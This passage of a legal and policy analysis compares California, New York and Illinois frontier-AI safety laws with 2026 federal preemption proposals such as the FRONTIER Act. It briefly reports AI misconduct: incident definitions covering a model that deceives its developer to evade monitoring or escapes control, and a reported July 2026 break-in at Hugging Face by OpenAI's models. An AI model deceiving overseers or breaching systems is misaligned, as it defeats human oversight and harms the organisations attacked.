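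SB 53 easily meets part of the definition, because California acted outside any federal program. It is harder to say whether the federal government has traditionally dominated AI model safety. California hardly needs the theory if a judge regards SB 53 as a product-safety law, but the theory becomes important if the judge accepts the opponents' view that the law concerns national security.

States can fill gaps in federal law and help enforce it, a benefit that Deeks and Eichensehr call "useful supplementation". In Grand Forks, North Dakota, a Chinese company planned a processing plant near a US military base. The federal committee that reviews foreign investment found that it had no jurisdiction, but the city stopped the project in 2023 after the Air Force warned of a significant threat to national security. Some states also check the reports that foreign buyers of farmland must file with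 the federal government, and refer suspected violations to their attorneys general.

State laws can also serve as experiments. Florida and Nebraska were among the states that barred TikTok from some or all government devices as early as August 2020, more than two years before Congress passed a similar rule for federal devices. States tried different exemptions and enforcement methods, which gave Congress several models to compare. States may also act sooner than Congress and know more about the weaknesses of their own utilities and computer systems.

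The arguments about gaps and experiments apply fairly well to frontier AI, since Congress has passed no comparable safety statute and the Illinois audit requirement will test an idea that California left out. The enforcement argument applies poorly, because states cannot help enforce federal duties that do not exist. Another difference is that Grand Forks acted at the Air Force's urging, whereas the current administration wants states to stop regulating AI development.

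Deeks and Eichensehr also see value in disagreement, which they call "productive friction". When Congress and the executive branch agree too readily on a security policy, nobody tests it for flaws. State opposition can force federal officials to give reasons. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people, the governors of New York and New Jersey refused to let the Soviet foreign minister's plane land at Kennedy Airport. The State Department complained but backed down when the White House sided with the governors.

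States can also reveal the costs of federal policy, since they hear from local businesses that lose trade to sanctions or export controls. Their laws can prompt federal agencies to enforce neglected rules. And Congress can use states to check the president by expressly allowing them to act, as it did in a 2007 law on divestment from Sudan.

For frontier AI, friction might come from disclosure. If a federal agency tested a model in secret and raised no objection to its release, outside experts could compare that decision with the risk summary that SB 53 requires, and the agency might have to explain its decision. This part of the theory has less evidence, however. Deeks and Eichensehr acknowledge that states have so far mostly reinforced the federal consensus on China and Russia. The governors' action in 1983 is also an awkward precedent, because opponents of state AI laws fear this kind of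 intervention in diplomacy.

### The costs, and a narrow role for courts

Deeks and Eichensehr concede that state action can complicate relations with foreign governments and make sensible federal policies less effective. States usually lack intelligence about foreign threats, so courts should often favor the federal assessment when a state law depends on such information. Foreign governments may also manipulate state and local officials, who often travel to China without the intelligence briefings that federal officials receive. A rival government could, for example, quietly encourage state rules that would slow American AI developers.

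Because of these costs, they think courts should strike down some of the current state measures against China and Russia, but on the narrowest available preemption theory. A judge would first ask whether the state is exercising a traditional responsibility, and whether that is its real purpose or a pretext for foreign policy. The state would have a stronger case if its law borrowed from federal standards or, where the danger could come from any foreign country, treated them all alike.

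If the judge still had to strike down the law, the judge would choose the ground that displaced the least state law, usually conflict preemption. A ruling of field preemption, or of dormant foreign-affairs preemption (a rarer doctrine that requires no conflicting federal act), could bar states from regulating an entire subject.

Their example of a good decision concerns New Jersey's sanctions on Russia. The state moved to bar Kyocera's American subsidiary from public contracts because its Japanese parent company also owned a Russian business. Kyocera had complied with federal sanctions, which were much narrower. A federal court held that the state law conflicted with those sanctions and blocked its enforcement against Kyocera, without deciding whether federal law excluded all state law in the field.

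If courts took a similar approach to SB 53, a conflict with federal law would displace only the conflicting requirement. For example, if California required a developer to publish details that the federal government had classified, a narrow ruling would excuse the developer from publishing them but leave the duty to report incidents in place. A ruling that frontier AI safety is an exclusively federal field would threaten all three state laws. SB 53 would also do fairly well on the preliminary questions, because it applies to developers generally and does not single out a foreign country.

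Judges do not have to follow this advice. Deeks and Eichensehr acknowledge that courts have sometimes leaned toward preemption in foreign-relations cases, where the usual presumption in favor of state law is weak or absent. They also say that courts should enforce an express preemption clause even if it leaves states almost no room. Their theory therefore supports state authority until Congress acts, but it gives Bonta no legal claim to a permanent floor.

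### Deciding for people who cannot vote

The main objection, which Ball and Rozenshtein raised against SB 1047, is that a large state may decide how to balance safety and progress for people who cannot vote there. Supporters cannot reply that the effects are local, because Bores's argument about competition works only if the rule binds rivals wherever they are based.

Supporters of state authority can answer that Americans in every state elect the Congress that can displace California's rule. The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress has often preempted state law to stop outlier states from imposing their preferences on the rest of the country. If a court struck down SB 53 before Congress acted, unelected developers would make the decision instead. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, made a related point in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*,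 calling the 2025 moratorium a gamble with "democratic accountability".

This answer assumes that Congress can correct a state's mistake, which is often difficult. A bill usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate and can still be vetoed, so a state rule that most Americans disliked might last for years. The same obstacles can also leave AI unregulated when most Americans want rules. The 99 to 1 Senate vote against the moratorium suggests that other states do not strongly object to California's influence, but the moratorium was very broad, and senators did not vote on SB 53 itself.

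The objection is stronger against some state laws than others. A disclosure law gives someone in Texas information about a model's dangers, though it also causes some expense or delay. If California could block the model's release, the same person might lose a useful product because of a decision Texans had no part in. Supporters of state authority have a much weaker answer in that case, especially if the danger is uncertain.

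California has itself accepted that one rule can be better than many. SB 53 prevents the state's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, according to the California State Assembly analysis. But the same statute created a state rule, and Wiener likewise wants Congress to create a federal rule before it displaces California's.

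## The case for federal leadership with a continuing state role

Many people who want Congress to lead on catastrophic AI risk also want states to keep a role. They accept that federal agencies have more money, more experts and better intelligence. But some would let Congress override a state rule only if it put a federal rule of similar strength in its place, and others would leave states free to set stricter rules than Congress does. In 2026, members of both parties wrote versions of this compromise into bills, and much of the argument over those bills was about a few words that determined which state laws they would override.

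### Bullock's argument for a federal regulator

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, has developed this position in the most detail. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) argues that AI may have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. The country might then need serious regulation, and Bullock expects the federal government to do nearly all of it. No state has comparable resources, and Bullock thinks only the federal government can realistically be trusted, constitutionally or practically, with complex, high-stakes security projects. Agencies cannot build the expertise for such projects in days or months, so Bullock wants Congress to start now.

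The best evidence for this view comes from Illinois. Its new law requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but does not explicitly give any agency the power to define them. The AI company chooses and pays its own auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient, with only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit to deter companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. A federal agency could license auditors, write rules on conflicts of interest, and revoke the licenses of auditors who broke them. Bullock considers the Illinois provisions well designed but doubts that the state could run a technical program for companies based elsewhere.

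California's law, SB 53, has a similar weakness. Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices in cursory terms, and Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to demand more. New York's Department of Financial Services can write some rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could.

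This argument is about which government would do the job well, so unlike Frazier's constitutional argument, it does not require a court to find that states lack the power to act. It is more persuasive for audits than for disclosure, as is Ball and Rozenshtein's point about expertise.

Capable agencies can also be unwilling to enforce a law. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns, but argues that a good statute would be ready when the politics changed. Until then, federal officials might ignore the strong law, and Californians would have given up a weak one that their state wanted to enforce.

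### One-to-one preemption

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) proposed that Congress displace state AI laws only where it enacts federal rules that address the same issue, an approach Bullock later called "one-to-one preemption". A federal law that required frontier developers to publish safety information could displace state transparency laws for frontier models. If it also protected whistleblowers at AI companies, it could displace state laws that do the same. It should not displace state rules on self-driving cars, because Congress would have put nothing in their place.

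The history of electricity is one of Bullock's main examples. In the 1880s, power plants had to be within a few miles of their customers, and cities did most of the regulation. States began to take over in 1907. Alternating current let companies send power over much longer distances, and in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress put the interstate wholesale market under a federal agency. States kept control of retail sales. Nobody could have drawn that boundary in the 1880s because the interstate market did not yet exist.

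Congress was also selective with airlines. The 1978 statute barred states from regulating prices, routes and services but left them free to legislate on lost luggage and airport zoning. The federal law on medical devices preempts much more, but it comes with an elaborate system of federal regulation. Bullock concludes that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law, for a limited time, once it knows what federal policy it wants. Bullock writes that even three years may be too long for AI, because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before the time of writing.

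This history is a better argument for acting slowly than for acting quickly. The country took about fifty years to divide authority over electricity, but Bullock thinks AI could become a serious security problem within two years. If so, Congress may have to choose a federal rule before states have had much time to experiment.

It is also hard to say when a federal rule is equivalent to a state one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 with the state laws. The draft would give developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. But it would also create a licensing system for auditors, which no state has. A New Yorker could reasonably think the federal rules better overall, even though they would allow slower incident reporting.

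### What "specifically regulating" means

The June draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In a joint article for Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan credited the states with serious work but argued that AI risks cross state lines. Two days before the draft appeared, OpenAI had proposed that Congress take a similar route by turning recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

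The draft offered substantial federal regulation in exchange for preemption. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier AI laws, with duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently receives $15 million. State attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and help enforce the federal rules.

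How many state laws would be preempted depends on how courts read the preemption clause. On a literal reading, a law regulates development only if its text explicitly does so. Congress used this kind of test in the 2003 CAN-SPAM Act, which preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. On a functional reading, a court would look at what the law makes developers do, regardless of how its text describes the activity.

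Bullock expects courts to prefer the functional reading, because a state could otherwise avoid preemption by rewording its law. The Supreme Court faced such a case in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for running slaughterhouses, and California had banned the sale of certain pork on animal-welfare grounds. The Court struck down the sales ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. California won a later pork case in 2023, partly because no federal statute of this kind applied.

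The functional reading would apply widely because the draft defines development to include setting objectives for training, training and fine-tuning a model, and "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment", whether the model is safe enough to release. Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly preempt parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also probably preempt the law that replaced Colorado's AI Act. Trahan's office listed laws on child sexual abuse material among those the draft would preserve, but it gave them as examples of laws that apply to everyone, whereas the Texas provision applies only to AI.

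Laws about chatbots are harder to classify. Idaho regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public, which sounds like a rule about use. But if a company could protect children only by retraining its model, a court might call the law a rule about development. The draft would exempt laws on activities after deployment, including the "offering" of AI products, but it would still be unclear whether that exemption covers a law that companies can follow only by changing how they train their models.

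The line between regulating development and regulating use matters most for catastrophic risk, because a state that could regulate only use would have to wait for an attack before acting. But development continues after a product goes on sale. Developers keep fine-tuning models that are already in use, so work on the next version is development even while the public uses the current one.

The draft's sponsors said it did not match every state rule it preempted with an equivalent federal one. Trahan's office said the draft would also preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, video and audio. Neither provision is mainly about catastrophic risk, and the draft would replace the watermark rule with only voluntary standards. Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework yet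 proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, chiefly because it would block future state laws for three years while AI progressed rapidly.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

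### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, joined by two more members from each party. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) drops the phrase "specifically regulating". It would instead bar any state requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

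The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that this clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies" and is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois statute. For example, the bill has no section on whistleblowers, and it does not preempt state whistleblower protections. This is close to what Bullock asked for.

In other ways, the bill restricts the states more than the June draft did. Its preemption has no end date, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has criticized. ARI also objects that preemption would take effect at once, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The bill's timetable supports this objection, since large developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework and arrange an audit, but the section on state laws contains no delay. Congress could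 prevent a gap between the two by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.

ARI also warns that courts might apply the clause to ordinary safety problems affecting patients and consumers. This is plausible because the incident provision covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", while the disclosure and audit provisions refer to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models. If a state required the developer of a diagnostic model to report failures that had injured patients, the developer could argue that federal law barred the requirement. The federal reporting duty, which concerns frontier models, might not cover those failures.

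The word "new" may also cause trouble. Trahan's office plainly intends the clause to displace existing laws, but a state could argue that a duty it imposed in 2025 is not new. A court would probably look to the rest of the sentence, which bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting the word.

The federal government would gain much more power than under the June draft. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and license the auditors. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. Violators could owe $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

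No other federal official, including the president, could use another route to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. That limit would address one of Bullock's complaints about June 2026, when the Commerce Department stretched its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw a model. A developer could demand a hearing within weeks, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could also challenge a final order in court.

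States would enforce federal rules. Their attorneys general could obtain incident and audit reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal rules would create duties for states to enforce, which Deeks and Eichensehr's enforcement argument currently lacks. But the US attorney general would have priority, since a federal suit over an audit violation would block or pause a state's suit over the same violation. A state that found the federal standard too weak could not enforce a stronger one.

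The bill would also override part of state tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. Nobody could sue a licensed auditor over a catastrophe without clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might agree to certify a model that could do a billion dollars of damage. But Bullock thought the threat of a lawsuit was the only thing that might keep auditors honest in Illinois, so disciplining them would be left entirely to federal licensing.

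The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The turn toward a floor

In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Congress to set binding safety standards and let states add to them. The Senate draft that Stan described the same month would instead override state AI laws.

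In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* in The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary issue the order first and defend it later. Anthropic's bill would also let evaluators work without a license and would override some state laws. The company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

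Two proposals on November 19 came closer to what Bonta and other state officials want. Trahan proposed revisions that would keep stronger state rules. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards. The sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

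| Proposal | State laws preempted | For how long | Floor or ceiling | Federal powers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Three years | Ceiling | Rules for safety documents; licensed auditors; a larger CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, July) | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | No end date | Ceiling in those areas; Trahan's November revisions would keep stronger state rules | Minimum standards; licensed auditors; emergency orders |
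| Senate draft (reported in September) | State AI laws | Unclear | Ceiling | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's bill (leaked in October) | Some state laws, with the wording under revision | Unclear | Unclear | Power to block a model by proving imminent catastrophic risk in court |
| SAFE AI Act (outline, November) | None that give stronger protection | Not applicable | Floor | Mandatory frameworks and incident reports; civil penalties; emergency power |

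A federal floor would partly answer Ball and Rozenshtein's complaint that California decides for people who cannot vote there, because a Congress elected by the whole country would have chosen to let California go further. It would also protect residents if federal officials lost interest. But developers would not get the single national standard that Trahan and Obernolte offered them, and the strictest state could still set the rules for everyone. Developers can usually tolerate this when states differ over a reporting deadline, but a state that could keep a model off the market would be a much bigger obstacle. A floor would allow that too unless Congress wrote an exception.

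### A state test for biological risk

Suppose California required developers of frontier models to test, before release, whether the models could help a novice grow and spread a dangerous pathogen. The Great American AI Act draft would block this rule for three years, because its definition of development includes safety evaluation before deployment. California might rewrite the rule as a ban on offering untested models to its residents. Read literally, the draft might allow that, because it leaves rules about distribution to the states. But a court that followed the slaughterhouse case would strike down this version too, because a developer could comply only by running the test first.

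Under the original FRONTIER Act, the result would depend on how California designed the test. The state could not require the developer to publish the results, send them to a state agency, or have an outside laboratory run the test. A requirement only to run the test in-house appears to fall outside all three preempted areas, so California could pass one, but it would have trouble checking compliance unless a whistleblower came forward or the federal reports revealed a problem.

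A court might strike down even this version. The FRONTIER Act protects state rules on the use of AI only if they put no obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A developer could claim conflict preemption, citing those words as evidence that Congress wanted to leave safety testing to the federal government. A safer option for California would be to refuse to buy any model that had not passed the test, since the bill lets states set terms for the AI they buy.

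The SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revisions would probably leave the whole rule in place as a stronger state protection. If the Senate draft overrides state law as broadly as Stan reported, it would replace the test with the federal duty of care, and regulators or judges would have to decide whether a careful developer would have run such a test. The effect of Anthropic's bill depends on the wording that the company has promised to change.

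Losing the state test would matter less if a federal auditor insisted on an equally good one. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire auditors who judge whether their precautions are adequate. Those auditors might well ask for a biological test. Auditors of smaller developers that meet the bill's $1 billion spending threshold would check only whether the company had followed its own framework.

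The bill also uses a different standard, under which precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass the federal review despite a biological danger that California would have rejected.

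## What the state frontier AI laws require and where they yield to Washington

DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the three state laws Congress might displace share a core template, with long passages that match word for word. All three use SB 53's definitions of a frontier model (more than 10^26 operations) and of catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). The laws differ in how quickly companies must report incidents, who checks the companies' work, and how far each state defers to the federal government.

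### Who has to do what

Any company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. A startup with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue would still have to publish a short report with each release, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it would also have to tell employees who manage such risks about their whistleblower rights, and it could not retaliate against them for using those rights. It would face no civil penalty for a missing report or a false statement, because the relevant penalty sections cover only large developers.

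A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the government ways to check their claims. They hope the evidence from California will inform federal policy.

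States can therefore hold a company to its own promises, but none of the three laws lets a state block a release because a model is dangerous. New York's original text prohibited some releases, but the 2026 amendments replaced it. New York's law may still be stronger than California's because of a small difference in wording. California's SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how" a company approaches each topic, while the New York amendments, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), require a description "in detail". That gives New York a better basis for objecting to a framework as cursory as xAI's.

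New York and Illinois also require large developers to file statements that identify their owners and to pay a share of the cost of running the program. A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. This resembles a licensing system, but neither law lets officials reject a statement because they think the model is unsafe.

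Only Illinois requires audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure and assesses its internal controls, but does not have to decide whether its models are safe. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

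California's SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. The state has since enacted laws that create a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations that assess models, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported in September.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, which tied penalties to the cost of training, the maximum for the most serious violations would have been at least $10 million.

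### Incident reports

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

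Only deception can require a report before any harm has occurred. California chose this definition deliberately. A California State Assembly analysis lists among the bill's amendments one that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and the report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois also allows 72 hours but requires a report to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

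California's disclosure rules did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organization's security.

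Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. State officials could learn from these summaries about dangerous abilities in unreleased models. The summaries could also make a state office a target for foreign spies, though companies write them themselves and can leave out technical details.

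### Federal activity and federal contracts

All three laws exclude lawful federal activity from what they count as catastrophic risk. If the Defense Department lawfully used a model in a cyberattack on an enemy's power grid, the developer would not have to assess that danger in its framework. Because the exclusion applies only to the activity, a developer with military customers must still publish a framework about the dangers its models pose when others use them. The exclusion also does not cover what a foreign government does with a stolen model.

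California yields further to Washington when a developer has a federal contract. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. Suppose the Defense Department hired a company to adapt a model, and the contract barred the company from disclosing the model's risks outside the department. SB 53 might otherwise require the company to send California a summary of those risks. The company would not have to send that summary, but its other duties under the law would remain.

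This is a real concession, because a contract does not normally excuse a company from obeying a state statute, and courts let federal contracts displace state law only in limited circumstances. A federal agency that disliked SB 53 could write secrecy terms into its contracts, and California has agreed in advance to honor them where they strictly conflict with SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws have no such clause, so a company subject to them would have to argue that federal law overrides its state duties. SB 53 also keeps SB 1047's redundant clause on federal preemption.

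### Federal rules as substitutes

The most important clauses that defer to federal law let a company follow a federal rule in place of a state one. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The federal rule must be intended to address catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require any report to California. A company that tells the office it will follow the federal rule, and does so, satisfies SB 53's section on incident reporting. It must still meet the law's other requirements, including those for a safety framework.

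California keeps considerable control over this arrangement. A company that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it violates California law. Federal guidance can also qualify, so the state could penalize a large developer for ignoring advice that the federal government itself could not enforce. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the state's conditions.

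New York copied this arrangement but requires companies to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them. Illinois defers more broadly, since compliance with a qualifying federal rule can satisfy its entire act, but it is more demanding because the rule must also require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The state's emergency management agency must designate any federal rule that qualifies.

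These conditions could produce different results in different states even if Congress passed a serious federal law and left the state laws in place. California could accept the 15-day deadline in the Great American AI Act draft as equivalent to its own, while New York and Illinois could reject it as too slow.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update its definitions of terms such as "frontier model". The recommendations must follow a definition in federal law to the extent that it fits the purposes of SB 53. The Legislature decides whether to accept them.

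### Secrecy and sharing

Companies in all three states may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. It can decide what to redact without a federal official's approval. In Illinois, the auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the company may limit note-taking or require the auditor to read them on company premises.

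The redaction clauses cover documents that companies publish, not the confidential reports they send to state officials, which are exempt from state public-records laws. No state is required to share information with the federal government, but California, Illinois and New York may share incident reports. California and Illinois must "strongly consider" national-security risks before doing so, while New York's office has discretion over whether to consider those risks at all.

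| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful federal activity | Excluded from catastrophic risk | Excluded from catastrophic risk | Excluded from catastrophic risk |
| Conflict with a federal contract | State law yields if the conflict is strict | No clause | No clause |
| Federal rule as a substitute | State may accept an equivalent or stricter rule | State may accept one, but the company must send it copies of reports | State must accept one that also requires equivalent audits |
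| What the substitute can satisfy | Incident-reporting section | Incident-reporting duty | Entire act |
| National-security redactions | Allowed in published documents | Allowed in published documents | Allowed in published documents, but auditors see the originals |
| Sharing incident reports with Washington | Optional, after strongly considering security risks | Optional, with discretion over security risks | Optional, after strongly considering security risks |
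| Protection for employees who go to federal authorities | Yes | No clause | Yes |

### OpenAI's 2025 proposal

OpenAI wanted California to defer to the federal government much more broadly. Its letter to Newsom seven weeks before he signed SB 53, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency or signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's AI Code of Practice. OpenAI had already committed to work with CAISI, the federal testing body, and announced that it would sign the European code.

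Lehane argued that states lack the sensitive information and security expertise to test models. This is a good reason for California to encourage companies to work with CAISI, but a weaker reason to excuse them from publishing a safety framework, because the public cannot learn from CAISI's tests what precautions a company has promised to take. The proposal also did not require the federal agreement to be as strict as state law, so a company and an agency could have agreed on very little. Because a European code would also have been enough, the proposal was more about avoiding duplicate rules than about federal supremacy.

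SB 53 accepted a much narrower form of the idea, under which a federal rule can replace only the state's incident reporting and must be at least roughly as strict. OpenAI has since moved closer to the states' position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acts, though OpenAI still prefers federal rules for technical assessments that involve highly sensitive information.

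### If a foreign service steals the weights

Suppose that on March 1, 2028, a large developer in California discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights of one of its frontier models. The company also offers the model in New York and Illinois. Nobody has been hurt yet.

The company does not have to report the theft to any of the three states. Stealing weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. Even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, their theft by people does not meet the billion-dollar threshold, which counts damage from something the model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading control. The company may choose to call the FBI, but these laws do not require it to.

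A state attorney general could still seek a penalty under state law if the company had failed to follow the security practices in its framework. An employee responsible for managing such risks could also go to a federal authority, and California and Illinois would protect the employee from retaliation if the employee reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

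Now suppose the foreign service uses the model to attack a hospital's computers on March 22, and a patient dies. The company learns on March 24 that its stolen model was responsible. It must report to New York and Illinois by March 27 and to California by April 8. If it finds that more deaths are imminent, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the FBI or a state police force. Unless the company alerts a federal agency, the federal government might learn of the incident only if the company or a state chose to share the information. The public might see it only in the anonymized totals in the annual reports that all three states must produce by January 1, 2029.

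The company could not use the redaction clause to withhold parts of these incident reports. But the reports need only a few basic facts and a short description, so the company could leave out how American agents had detected the spies. If it had built the model for the Defense Department under a contract that barred it from telling anyone else about a breach, the contract would override California's reporting requirement. New York and Illinois would still require a report unless a court held that federal law displaced the duty.

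Federal investigators might have good reason to keep the theft secret for a while, but none of the three laws lets them delay a report. California's data-breach law, by contrast, lets a company postpone telling customers if the police say notice would impede an investigation. The lack of a similar provision in the AI laws is a limited flaw, because their reports go to officials and not to the public.

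The larger problem is that a state may not learn of the theft in time to prevent an attack. This undermines both the claim that state laws interfere with counterintelligence and the claim that they fill a gap in national defense. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Requiring reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt would help, but it would also involve state officials much earlier in cases of foreign espionage.

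### Conceding federal primacy or avoiding conflict

California gives way to federal contracts, lets companies redact documents for national security, and accepts federal reporting rules. Opponents of the state laws could argue that by making so many allowances, the state admits it is regulating a federal subject.

Most of the clauses do not concede federal primacy, because a weaker federal rule would not displace the state's. State officials decide whether a federal rule is strict enough, and the state can punish a large developer for breaking the federal rule. Illinois even calls the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", though this clause is aimed at its cities, not at Washington.

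Recent proposals in California also make the admission theory less plausible. In November 2026, Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing. Under the proposals, the state could also order a model shut down immediately in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation. These proposals are not law and cannot prove what legislators intended in 2025, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that California considers the subject a federal matter.

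The more convincing reading is that the clauses are meant to remove conflicts that might lead a court to preempt the laws. A company may redact classified information that federal law bars it from publishing, and a company that already reports incidents to a federal agency may be able to avoid a separate state process. The law firm Thompson Coburn describes the Illinois substitution clause as designed to minimize conflict with federal law.

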